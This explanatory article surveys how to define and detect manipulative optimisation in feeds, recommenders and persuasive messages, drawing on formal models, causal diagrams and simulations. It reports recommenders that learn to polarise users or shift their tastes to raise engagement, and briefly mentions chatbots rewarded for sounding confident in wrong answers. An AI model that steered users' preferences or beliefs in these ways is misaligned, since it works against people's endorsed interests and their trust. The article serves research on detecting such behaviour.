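# Detecting manipulative optimisation in feeds, recommender systems and persuasive content

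## What makes a feed or a message manipulative

Manipulative optimisation is the tuning of content, or of the software that selects it, so that a number such as clicks, watch time, sales or agreement rises because people are influenced in ways they do not notice or would not endorse. The tuning can be done by a person comparing two headlines or by a machine-learning system that adjusts itself. The term applies to both feeds and persuasive messages. A feed is the stream of items that a social network, video site or shop shows each user, and a recommender system is the software that chooses and orders those items. A persuasive message is an advertisement, campaign text, chatbot reply or similar content that somebody has refined using a measure of its effect.

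Nearly all communication seeks to influence someone, so it is hard to say which influence counts as manipulation. It is also hard to find evidence of manipulation in systems whose owners keep most of the workings private. Lawmakers have begun to act before these problems are solved. In *Better Feeds*, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) counted more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 35 US states between 2023 and 2024.

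### How a ranked feed is made

Most large feeds rely on engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Moehring and colleagues describe four stages in building a feed. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then uses a fast method that needs little computation to narrow what may be billions of items to some hundreds that might interest this user. Ranking scores each remaining item. Re-ranking adjusts the order for side goals, such as breaking up a run of posts from one account.

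Scoring takes two steps. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely the user is to like the post, reply to it, share it and so on. A formula then multiplies each probability by a weight that the company chooses and adds up the results. According to the documentation that X (2026) released with the code of its "For You" feed, the model predicts fifteen actions, and blocking, muting or reporting an author carries a negative weight.

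The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, and two posts compete for the top place.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 10% | 1% | 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20 |
| Provoking | 4% | 3% | 0.04 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.34 |

The provoking post ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. It leads only if a reply is worth more than three likes; at exactly three, the two posts tie. A penalty for muting can also put the useful post first. If muting has a weight of −15, and there is a 1% chance that the user mutes the provoking post's author and no chance that they mute the useful post's author, the provoking post's score falls to 0.19.

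A feed can promote provocative posts without anyone intending to provoke people. Its predictions may be perfectly accurate, and its ranking formula may have no term for anger. But writers who notice which posts spread will write more like them, so the formula's weights influence what people post as well as what they see.

Persuasive messages go through a shorter version of the same loop. An advertiser tries many wordings and keeps the one that sells. A developer who trains a chatbot on human ratings rewards whatever raters approve of, including a confident tone in a wrong answer.

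### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews definitions of manipulation from philosophers and computer scientists and finds that they depend on four properties, each of which is a matter of degree and only partly measurable.

A system has an incentive to influence people when changing their behaviour, beliefs, preferences or mood would raise the score that its training rewards. An analyst can look for such an incentive by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether a path from the system's choices to its score runs through the user's state of mind. Dependence on a feed takes time to develop, so encouraging it does little to raise the score of a ranker that counts only the next click, but can do much more for one that counts clicks over many months. Engineers may still push a next-click ranker towards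 long-range influence if they retrain it repeatedly and keep whichever version performs best. An incentive alone proves little, because the system may lack the data or the capacity to act on it, and some such incentives are welcome. For example, software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn fastest raises its score by changing what pupils believe.

In this literature, a system has intent if an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This implies nothing about an inner life. Requiring intent rules out accidents, since a recommender that tries items at random to gather data will sometimes show something manipulative. Hal Ashton has proposed a test modelled on criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it had other actions open to it, can observe the result, foresees that its action will produce it, and benefits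 from it. Another approach is to make users in a simulation indifferent to provocation and see whether the ranker stops serving it. If it does, chance is a poor explanation for the earlier pattern. Ashton's test is hard to apply because it requires knowing what the system foresees, which is rarely written down in a large neural network. Researchers also have not agreed on how much planning is enough.

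Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking users whether a feed changed them is unreliable, because people misjudge how feeds work and the question itself encourages them to say yes. How well users can predict the system's behaviour is a more workable proxy. By that standard, though, nearly every commercial feed is covert, including harmless ones, because hardly anyone can say why a given video appeared. Some manipulation is also done openly. The philosopher Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* cites Anne Barnhill's example of a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York and tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels guilty and cancels.

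Judging harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Users' earlier selves are a bad baseline, because people change anyway and a news feed is supposed to change beliefs. Some researchers therefore try to estimate how a person's preferences would have drifted without a recommender. As Carroll and colleagues point out, "no recommender" could mean a random feed, a newest-first feed, a competitor's product or no platform at all, and someone has to choose. Someone also has to decide which changes are bad, and people will disagree about this for political opinions. Harm and manipulation also don't always coincide. Making organ donation the default on a form raises registrations through inertia, and many people think the result is good but still object to the method.

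A workable definition has to combine these properties, and definitions differ in how they do so. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, used incentive, intent and covertness to define the phrase "purposefully manipulative" in the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023, which separately required significant harm. They treated covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation, with guilt trips as the standard exception. They also wanted the law to cover preferences as well as behaviour, because a change in preferences may not affect behaviour until much later. This seems right for feeds, since a test that measures only this week's clicks would miss a slow change of taste.

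### Persuasion, deception, coercion and addictive design

Manipulation is hardest to distinguish from open persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to endorse their new beliefs authentically, and manipulation as influence without their full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) focuses instead on whether the process of influence bypasses or degrades the target's capacity to reason. Neither uses emotion to separate manipulation from persuasion. A graphic film about the dangers of smoking may frighten viewers without telling them anything new, but they know its purpose and can argue with it, and few people would call it manipulative.

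Deception works by planting a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. Carroll and colleagues count deception as a special case of manipulation, and many other cases involve no false belief. In their example, a recommender steers people into a long video series without telling them anything false, and they keep watching because of the hours they have already spent.

Coercion removes a person's acceptable alternatives but leaves their reasoning intact. If a search engine hides results that do not serve its objective, someone who depends on it alone may still choose sensibly from the rest. Carroll and colleagues propose that people who know about an influence are persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. The daughter in Barnhill's case does not fit this rule, because she knew about the influence and perhaps resented it, but could still have boarded the plane. Because of cases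 like hers, Klenk looks for a defining feature of manipulation other than secrecy.

Addictive design means interface features, such as infinite scroll and autoplay, that encourage compulsive use. Autoplay visibly starts the next video for every user, however the platform ranks content. It can appear in a feed that simply shows the newest posts first, and removing it doesn't prevent a platform from ranking posts manipulatively. Addictive design and manipulative ranking often occur together and reinforce each other, which is a reason for investigators to test them separately. For example, if screen time falls after a platform switches off autoplay, that doesn't show whether its ranking is manipulative.

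### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, even when no machines are involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) groups the main accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure short of coercion. Each account fits some cases and misses others. The trickery account, for example, misses nagging, which applies pressure without a trick.

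Many of these accounts assume that a manipulator intends to manipulate. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim to get one's way and be reckless about the means, and that the manipulator need not be aware of having that aim. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who showers extravagant gifts on relatives who neglect her. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty, and Joan is plausibly manipulating them without consciously intending to.

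The Encyclopedia then considers an algorithm that tries out content, notifications and layouts and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. The algorithm may well settle on influences that anyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. One response is that manipulation does not require intent. Another is that it does, so the algorithm does not manipulate, however bad its effects. Two intermediate views are that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, and that the fault lies with designers who were careless about how their system would influence people.

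Klenk's own answer is that manipulation is careless influence, meaning influence that disregards whether its method reveals to people any reason to do what the influencer wants. He later renamed the feature indifference, explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" suggested lazy people, when many manipulators are meticulous schemers. The account fits ranked feeds unusually well. In the invented example above, a reply counts for 10 whether the post gave the user something to think about or merely upset them. But the account may be too broad, since a formula that counts only replies is just as indifferent when it happens to surface something excellent. Taken strictly, the account would make most engagement ranking suspect, whatever its effect on users.

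The dispute affects what evidence investigators need. If manipulation requires a guilty mind, they need internal emails and testimony, but if indifference is sufficient, the ranking objective and the record of what the company checked may be enough. Carroll and colleagues take a middle course. They ask only whether the system behaves as though it were planning, and they insist that designers remain responsible either way.

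### Ranking on behaviour and what people want on reflection

In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) argues that the fault lies in the data rankers learn from. Brown starts from Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which people simply find themselves having, and second-order desires, which they endorse when they reflect. Acting on second-order desires is part of being oneself, but rankers learn mainly from behaviour, which is a poor guide to those desires. Brown imagines a user who stops at a video for twelve seconds. The user may enjoy such videos, may have found this one eye-catching but a waste of time, may have watched it out of loathing, or may have been talking to their spouse. The log is the same in every case, and the recommender will probably respond by showing more videos of that kind. Brown concludes that recommenders work against second-order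 desires by design.

He supports this with an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. This is good evidence that people use their phones more than they would choose in advance, but it does not separate the effect of ranking from the effects of other things that keep people on their phones.

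"By design" is also too strong for systems that use more than clicks. Moehring and colleagues place signals on a scale from impulsive to deliberative, with quick likes near one end and bookmarks, survey answers and user settings near the other. A ranker can give more weight to the deliberative signals, though even these can be misread. A long comment usually suggests thought, but some people write long comments in a rage. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, defended engagement itself in an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, arguing that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it.

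Misreading people is different from manipulating them. A ranker that wrongly counts a pause as interest serves its user badly, but it becomes manipulative when it gains by turning the user into someone who pauses more often. Unplanned influence can also be welcome. Brown recounts how the BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian and bisexual themes. She had not asked for these recommendations, but they helped her understand herself.

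### What a detector has to establish

The discussion above raises three questions. Does the system gain from influencing people? Does it actually influence them? Would they endorse the influence if they understood it?

The ranking objective and training set-up can show whether a system has an incentive to influence its users, sometimes without any user data. Showing that it changed them requires comparing people who were exposed to the influence with similar people who were not, because a feed full of angry posts may only reflect an audience that was already angry. Neither test requires proof of intent. A court may need that proof to assign blame, but the effect on a user whose tastes have shifted is the same whether or not an engineer planned it.

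Whether people endorse an influence on them depends on both its covertness and its harm, and only they can say whether they endorse it. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance what they want, for instance how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The two answers can conflict. Someone whom a feed has made angrier about politics may by then be glad of the anger, so the later answer is not enough on its own.

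## Formal models of the content system as an opponent

An analyst can often work out whether a content system stands to gain from influencing people before anyone has collected data on its users. A common way is to treat the system and the user as two players in a game. The system is the user's opponent if it adapts to the user's responses and its score rises as the user moves away from what they would endorse. It does not need to have any ill will. A misleading billboard is not an opponent, because it does not adapt to anyone. Software that picks maths exercises does adapt, but it is not an opponent either, because its score rises when pupils learn what they came to learn.

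The game between a feed and its user is rarely strictly zero-sum, since both gain from a good video and both lose when the user gets bored and leaves. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) adds creators to the feedback loop, because what they post also depends on what the feed promotes.

Endorsement is hard to check because a person's standards can change along with their tastes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Bob, who never wants to be shown conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them. If a system turns him into a believer, he will always want to see them. No policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to show, is best by both standards. Judging by Bob's original wishes protects him here, but if he had started out as a believer and later begun to doubt, a system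 scored on those wishes would do best by pushing him back into belief. The paper compares eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts and finds a fault in each. One of them accepts a policy only if every version of the person prefers it to the system doing nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing passes.

### Tracing a path from posts to clicks

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects. It marks the system's decision, the score that training rewards and the things that connect them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, drew one for a feed trained to collect clicks. One arrow runs straight from the posts to the clicks, because people can click only on what is in front of them. There is also a longer route:

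posts shown → user's opinions → clicks

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable, such as the user's opinions, if changing that variable is a means of raising the system's score. To test for this exactly, suppose the system could choose one post purely for its effect on the user's opinions, while the user still decided whether to click on the usual post. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, that choice would change the expected number of clicks. The system has no such incentive on the opinions the user held before the session, because they affect clicks but no post can change them.

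Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path runs from the decision through the variable to the score. An analyst can therefore rule out the incentive if there is no such path. If there is one, the incentive is possible, but whether the real system has it, and how strongly, depends on numbers that the diagram leaves out. Drawing the diagram also requires knowing what causes what. Carroll and colleagues point out in their earlier work on manipulation that it is often unclear where a person's preferences end and their beliefs begin, so even the choice of which variables to draw is open to dispute.

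Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, extended the diagram over many steps to cover reinforcement learning, which trains software to collect as much reward as possible over a series of actions. They consider two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a node for users' interests, which the system never observes. A path runs from today's recommendation through that node to later clicks, so the system can have an incentive to change those interests even though it keeps no record of them.

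Kasirzadeh and Evans call this kind of steering user tampering, and they distinguish being able to learn it from having learned it. To show that a system has learned it, they propose comparing the system with a hypothetical copy that received the same training in a world where recommendations don't affect later preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real system exploits tampering. Outsiders cannot run this comparison on a live platform, but a researcher with a simulator can.

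The diagram also suggests a repair. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts, not the clicks it gets. If that model describes the user as they were at the start, the system gains no reward by changing their opinions. The model has to learn from posts offered one at a time, or its predictions will include the effects of earlier posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that this is a quick fix. A user who takes up politics of their own accord would keep getting the old feed, which is a milder form of Bob's trap, and nobody yet knows how to simulate how tastes would change without the system.

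### How far ahead the score reaches

Even when a path exists, steering has to produce a net gain within the period that the score covers. For example, a hypothetical feed can either serve a user's current tastes, which gets 0.5 clicks a step, or steer the user towards content that holds their attention better. Steering gets 0.3 clicks a step for the first three steps, while the user is reluctant, and 0.8 a step after that.

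| Steps counted | Serving current tastes | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

A system that looks only one step ahead never steers, because steering scores 0.3 on that step and not steering scores 0.5. The two policies tie at five steps, and steering scores higher from six onwards. Designers often make later clicks count for less. In the ten-step case, steering scores lower than not steering if each step counts for less than about 76% of the one before.

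The same numbers would fit a music service that plays three unfamiliar jazz records to a listener who then comes to love jazz, so they do not show that steering is bad. Carroll, Foote and colleagues likewise note that the influence on Bob can look welcome if the same mathematics is given a different story.

They also prove a general result for simple cases in which a single action permanently changes the user. If the changed user yields a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged user ever could, every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough. The result assumes that reward reflects what the user clicks on or approves of at the time, as it usually does in reinforcement-learning recommenders. In Bob's case, the first conspiracy video gives a reward of −100 and each later one gives 100, so converting him produces a net gain from the third step.

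Giving a system a short planning horizon is not always safest, because some kinds of influence increase clicks immediately. Suppose that clickbait gets 0.7 clicks in the first step, but the disappointed user then clicks only 0.4 times a step on anything. Honest headlines get a steady 0.5. Clickbait gets more clicks over one step, the same number over three and fewer over ten (4.3 against 5.0). According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Retraining can also lengthen a horizon that looks short. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) warns that population-based training, which keeps the better performers among many versions of a system, can expose a previously hidden incentive to change users.

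De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning, which can optimise for outcomes beyond the next click, as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed in recommender systems. Exceptions include *RecoMind* (2025), which applied it to whole sessions on a video streaming platform and raised engagement. Simpler methods can also look past the next click. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe one now used on Pinterest's home feed, search, related images and notifications. It credits a recommended image with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow later in the session, and treats very brief looks as a bad sign. The engineers looked for behaviour that preceded a user's change from at most one active day a week to at least three. They use the term "rabbit hole" approvingly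 for a chain of clicks from image to image.

Pinterest's score therefore covers more than one step, although Wang and colleagues still consider full reinforcement learning hard to deploy. We can no longer assume that commercial feeds optimise over too short a horizon for steering users to improve their scores. This does not show that Pinterest steers anyone, and users may well be glad to have found the images they save.

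### Persuasion with true statements

A sender can also gain by changing people's beliefs without telling them anything false. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and can choose which investigation to run but must report the result honestly.

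The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 of the guilty and for 30 of the 70 innocent. A judge who sees this result puts the chance of guilt at 30 in 60, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts 60% of all defendants.

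The judge is not deceived, because she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, and her beliefs are right on average (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). Yet only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation. The judge would reach the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100 if she acquitted everyone, and she still gets 70 right with the investigation, because 30 wrongful convictions replace 30 wrongful acquittals. A stricter standard of proof limits the damage. If she required a 75% probability of guilt, the prosecutor could get at most 40 convictions. As long as the prior probability of guilt is below the judge's threshold, the highest possible conviction rate is the prior divided by the threshold.

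An online shop that chooses which genuine reviews to display is in a similar position to the prosecutor, except that its customers rarely know how it chooses. Somebody who takes a page of favourable reviews for a fair sample might buy everything, so the 60% ceiling no longer applies. Checking each review for accuracy would not reveal the selection, so an investigator would have to compare the displayed reviews with the full set. The prosecutor's optimal investigation also produces a recognisable pattern, in which favourable results are only just convincing enough and unfavourable ones are conclusive.

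Platforms usually do not know what each user already believes. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know the judge's prior. When there are two possible states of the world, it identifies the best signals against the least favourable priors. A platform can also adapt to users by testing what convinces them.

### A poor proxy instead of an enemy

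A platform can fail its users without being their opponent. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that wants its users to be happy but sees only what they do. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side. When an item appeals to the impulsive side, which happens with probability p, the user goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. When an item has no such appeal, the reflective side decides whether to stay. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective side still has an appetite for more. While that appetite lasts, an item is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth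 W elsewhere. The expected results of a visit are:

items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items that the user is glad to have seen. The second covers the rest of the visit, when the user has had enough but keeps scrolling. If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective side does not open the app at all. With invented values of v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, greater moreishness has this effect:

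| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

As moreishness increases, the company sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the collapse as the user going "cold turkey", and they prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement peaks where the user gets no net benefit. The company could also have reached six items a visit with no moreishness, by holding the user's interest for longer. Raising q from 0.8 to 0.833 does this and gives a net benefit of 3.0, twice what the user gets from six items at p = 0.5. Session lengths alone cannot show which change occurred. A browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the user's past clicks has the same limitation, even if its maker has no commercial motive.

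Moreish content is not always bad in this model. If it is also more enjoyable, making it more moreish can benefit users up to a point and harm them beyond it. The model favours the user's reflective side by treating its wishes as the real ones. It also assumes that users' tastes stay the same even when they scroll for too long, which is the main difference from steering.

A proxy can fail even when users don't have weak will. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models a benevolent recommender with a noisy measure of whether each user has majority or minority tastes. If the noise affects both groups alike, minority content's share of recommendations is at most the minority's share of users, and often less. If the noise affects them differently, minority content can get anything from nothing to twice that share, so when 30% of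 users have minority tastes, up to 60% of recommendations can be minority content. The mathematics is the same as in the prosecutor example, with measurement error in place of the investigation. A lopsided feed is therefore only weak evidence that a recommender is working against its users.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines whether users can correct the proxy themselves. It models users who choose what to start but not how long they continue, such as a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. If the singer's songs hold her for ten minutes and calm music for four, calm music becomes the better choice for the algorithm only when she accepts the singer less than 40% of the time. Each refusal means giving up something she would have enjoyed, so refusing is worthwhile only if she gives enough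 weight to later recommendations in the same session. If she looks ahead less than a critical horizon, she ends up serving the algorithm's objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that means "not this", shortens the horizon she needs.

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a game in which users coordinate their ratings to change what the algorithm promotes. If the platform's payoff is total engagement, that payoff can be higher when users protest in this way than when they rate honestly, so collective action does not necessarily put pressure on the platform.

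### Users who get what they want

With p = 0, the formulas above describe a platform with satisfied users. People open the app only if it is worth more than the alternatives, and they leave when they have had enough. If sessions grow longer because interest lasts longer, users are better off. Shirali likewise notes that when the time people spend is proportional to the value they get, serving their interests amounts to maximising engagement.

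This view fits Stray's point that people who keep returning to a product are probably getting something out of it. A feed full of trivia may be what a tired person wanted. The view can also explain why a feed keeps drifting in one direction. The video platform in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) represents each user by a set of numbers inferred from past engagement. As those estimates improve, the feed may change a lot while the user's tastes stay the same.

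The strict version, in which nobody ever overconsumes, is harder to defend. Most participants in the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song set binding limits on their phone use, which people with no inner conflict would have no reason to do. That result favours the poor-proxy model for phones in general, but it does not show how many users of any one feed fit the model.

### Predictions that separate the models

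All three models are compatible with rising engagement, so they have to be told apart by other evidence.

| Observation | Steering opponent | Poor proxy | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks given up early on | Yes, on items that make later content pay better | Only while trying items out | Only while trying items out |
| Tastes outside the feed, compared with similar people who did not use it | Move towards whatever scores well | No lasting change | No change, or one that users would have welcomed in advance |
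| Users' own views | Object beforehand, may approve later | Want shorter visits, before and after | Content with their visits, before and after |
| Quitting | Rare, because a long horizon counts the lost clicks | Sudden, after a period of heavy use | When something better comes along |
| A cheap "less of this" button | Helps only where it also raises the score | Makes the feed better by users' own account | Changes little |

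The most distinctive sign of steering is an early sacrifice, where the recommender shows items that do badly at first. This is easy to misread, because a recommender that is learning about a new user also shows such items. The comparison proposed by Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguishes the two by considering a world where tastes never change. A system would still try things out there, but it would gain nothing from steering.

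Evidence that users' tastes have changed has to come from somewhere the recommender does not control, such as what they choose from a plain list. Inside the feed, a user whose tastes have changed looks much like one whose tastes the system has learned to predict better. Even a real change fits the steering model only if it raises the system's score and the user would have objected to it beforehand.

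The button is the most practical of these tests because a company can run it as an ordinary experiment. If users say the feed has improved but engagement falls, the company has learned that engagement was a poor proxy for what users want. If it then removes the button to recover the lost engagement, it can no longer claim to mean well, even though the feed may not have changed anyone's tastes.

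## Simulations and laboratory games against a trained opponent

A causal diagram can show that a recommender would gain by changing its users, but not whether it would learn how to do so through ordinary training. Researchers have tried to find out in two ways. Some train recommenders on simulated users, whose tastes they can check at any time. Others train software to steer real people in simple games, where the choice may just be between a square on the left and one on the right.

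### An agent that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans followed their definition of user tampering with a small simulation. An agent recommends 30 political articles to a simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. The user has a separate probability of clicking on articles from each source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two. The agent observes only how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many of them the user has clicked on.

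Kasirzadeh and Evans added one rule, that showing a left-wing user a right-wing article makes that user more likely to click on left-wing articles afterwards, up to a maximum of 75%, and the reverse for right-wing users. They based this on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised. They then trained the agent with Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. They chose the simplest version because it provably converges on the best policy. The neural-network version that suits industrial systems might have settled on a good harmless policy and missed a better harmful one.

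With left-wing users, the trained agent recommends left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session and uses the clicks to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it recommends mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom click on. In the second half it recommends left-wing articles, which the users are now keener on. It does the reverse with right-wing users. The agent goes through the same stages with users who were not in its training, including one who clicks on half of all left-wing articles and 5% of everything else.

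Simple arithmetic shows why this increases clicks. A strong-left user who sees only left-wing articles clicks on 12 of the 30 on average. Suppose ten right-wing articles are enough to raise the user's interest in left-wing ones to the 75% maximum. The user then clicks on an average of one of those ten and 15 of the 20 left-wing articles that follow, for a total of 16. Showing right-wing articles first produces more clicks as long as it takes no more than 16 of them to reach the maximum.

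The simulation also included a centrist user whose tastes recommendations could not change. The agent mostly recommended centrist articles to this user from the start. An agent that was only gathering information would have had no reason to treat the centrist so differently. The unpopular articles in the second quarter therefore look like the early sacrifice that distinguishes steering from exploration.

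Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that recommends at random for the first ten articles and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It scored about as well as the trained agent, yet the agent learned to polarise people again each time they retrained it. This worries them because training favoured the harmful policy even though a much milder one was nearly as good. However, the crude policy also polarises people a little by accident, and benefits from it, because about three of its ten random articles come from the side that the user opposes.

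### Forecasting what a new feed would do

Kasirzadeh and Evans could observe the polarisation directly because they had programmed the simulated users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to forecast induced preference shifts, the changes that a recommender causes in what users want. Their method uses records that platforms already keep, and can be applied before a new recommender goes live.

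The method starts with logs of the items each user was offered and the item each user picked. From these, a neural network learns to estimate what the user will want next. Since no log contains anybody's preferences, the researchers have to assume how preferences lead to choices:

chance of picking an item ∝ its share of the list × exp(β × how well it matches the user's tastes)

The number β sets how predictable the user is. If it is zero, the user picks at random from the items offered, and if it is large, the user nearly always picks the best match. The network learns by fitting preferences that would reproduce the recorded choices when put through this formula.

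The trained network can then simulate a user. It estimates a person's current tastes from their history. The untested recommender produces a list, the simulated user picks from it, and the pick is added to the history for the next round. Repeating this many times forecasts how tastes would develop under that recommender.

The ideal baseline for a forecast would be how a person's tastes would develop if that person could see and take in all the content there is. Since nobody can do this, Carroll and colleagues use a recommender that picks items at random, and they call the changes under it natural preference shifts. If the new recommender changes people's tastes in a quite different way, that is a reason to investigate it.

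They measure the difference by asking how much another version of the user would have valued the same items. Their model represents both tastes and items as directions. Engagement is positive when the two point roughly the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite ways. They can therefore score the items a changed user picks against the user's current tastes, the user's original tastes, or the tastes the user would have had under random recommendations.

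Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users so they could check the forecasts against the truth. They compared recommenders that had a one-step planning horizon with ones that had longer horizons, and the table gives the average total per user.

| Recommender | Engagement by current tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
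| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning over a longer horizon raised engagement by 31%, so a company that measured only engagement would have considered it a success. But the recommended items had no net value when judged by users' initial tastes, and negative net value when judged by the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations. The short-horizon recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction but less far, so a shorter horizon reduced the problem without eliminating it.

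The penalised recommenders trained on the equally weighted sum of all three scores. They could no longer do well just by making users easy to please, because the other two scores would fall. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss in engagement as slight. Engagement was 8% lower than with the short-horizon recommender but 30% lower than with the long-horizon one, which few companies would consider slight, so the apparent loss depends on which kind a platform already uses.

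In the last row, the items that the penalised long-horizon recommender supplied suited users' initial tastes (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). Taken too far, a penalty of this kind would keep serving tastes that users no longer have, as happened to Bob in the earlier example about conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept that nobody would want a system that actively stopped people's tastes from changing, which is one reason they mix several scores. The result for the penalised short-horizon recommender is hard to interpret. It got more engagement than the ordinary short-horizon one, but Carroll and colleagues call its behaviour somewhat arbitrary because it pursues a long-term goal one step at a time.

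All the scores in the table rely on perfect knowledge of the simulated users. A real auditor would have only the learned network, which overestimated the worst recommender's score. It put the long-horizon recommender at 2.05 by natural tastes, when the true figure was −1.09. An auditor who saw 2.05 could easily have concluded that this recommender was about as mild as the short-horizon one, whose true score was 2.01. When the three scores are added together, the network's estimates still put the penalised version well ahead, at 14.87 against 8.91 (the true totals were 16.05 and 6.33). On this evidence, the method is better at comparing two recommenders than at showing that one is safe.

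The error probably arose because the network was trained on logs of other recommenders and had to predict how people would react to something new. Logs from many different recommenders would help. The assumed formula for choices is another weak point, but a company can partly check it by measuring how well the network predicts which items people pick. Those predictions also got worse when Carroll and colleagues gave the network a wrong formula.

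### Users who were made to be steered

The main objection to these simulations is that the researchers built in the steering they found. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users gradually adopt tastes that suit the content they expect to see, an idea from an economic theory by Douglas Bernheim and colleagues. Carroll and colleagues also made users with certain tastes more predictable. Predictable users are easier to satisfy, so a recommender that looks ahead has a reason to shift users towards those tastes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ.

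This is a good reason not to treat the results as evidence about people. If right-wing articles had made left-wing users more curious about the other side, the same Q-learning agent might have learned to broaden their reading. The objection has less force when the simulations are treated as a test of training methods. Nobody told the agent that users could be polarised, or rewarded it for polarising them. It learned this from clicks, along with which users it could not influence. If real tastes respond to a feed in some exploitable way, we should expect a capable enough system with a long enough horizon to find it. Measuring how strongly real tastes respond requires experiments on people.

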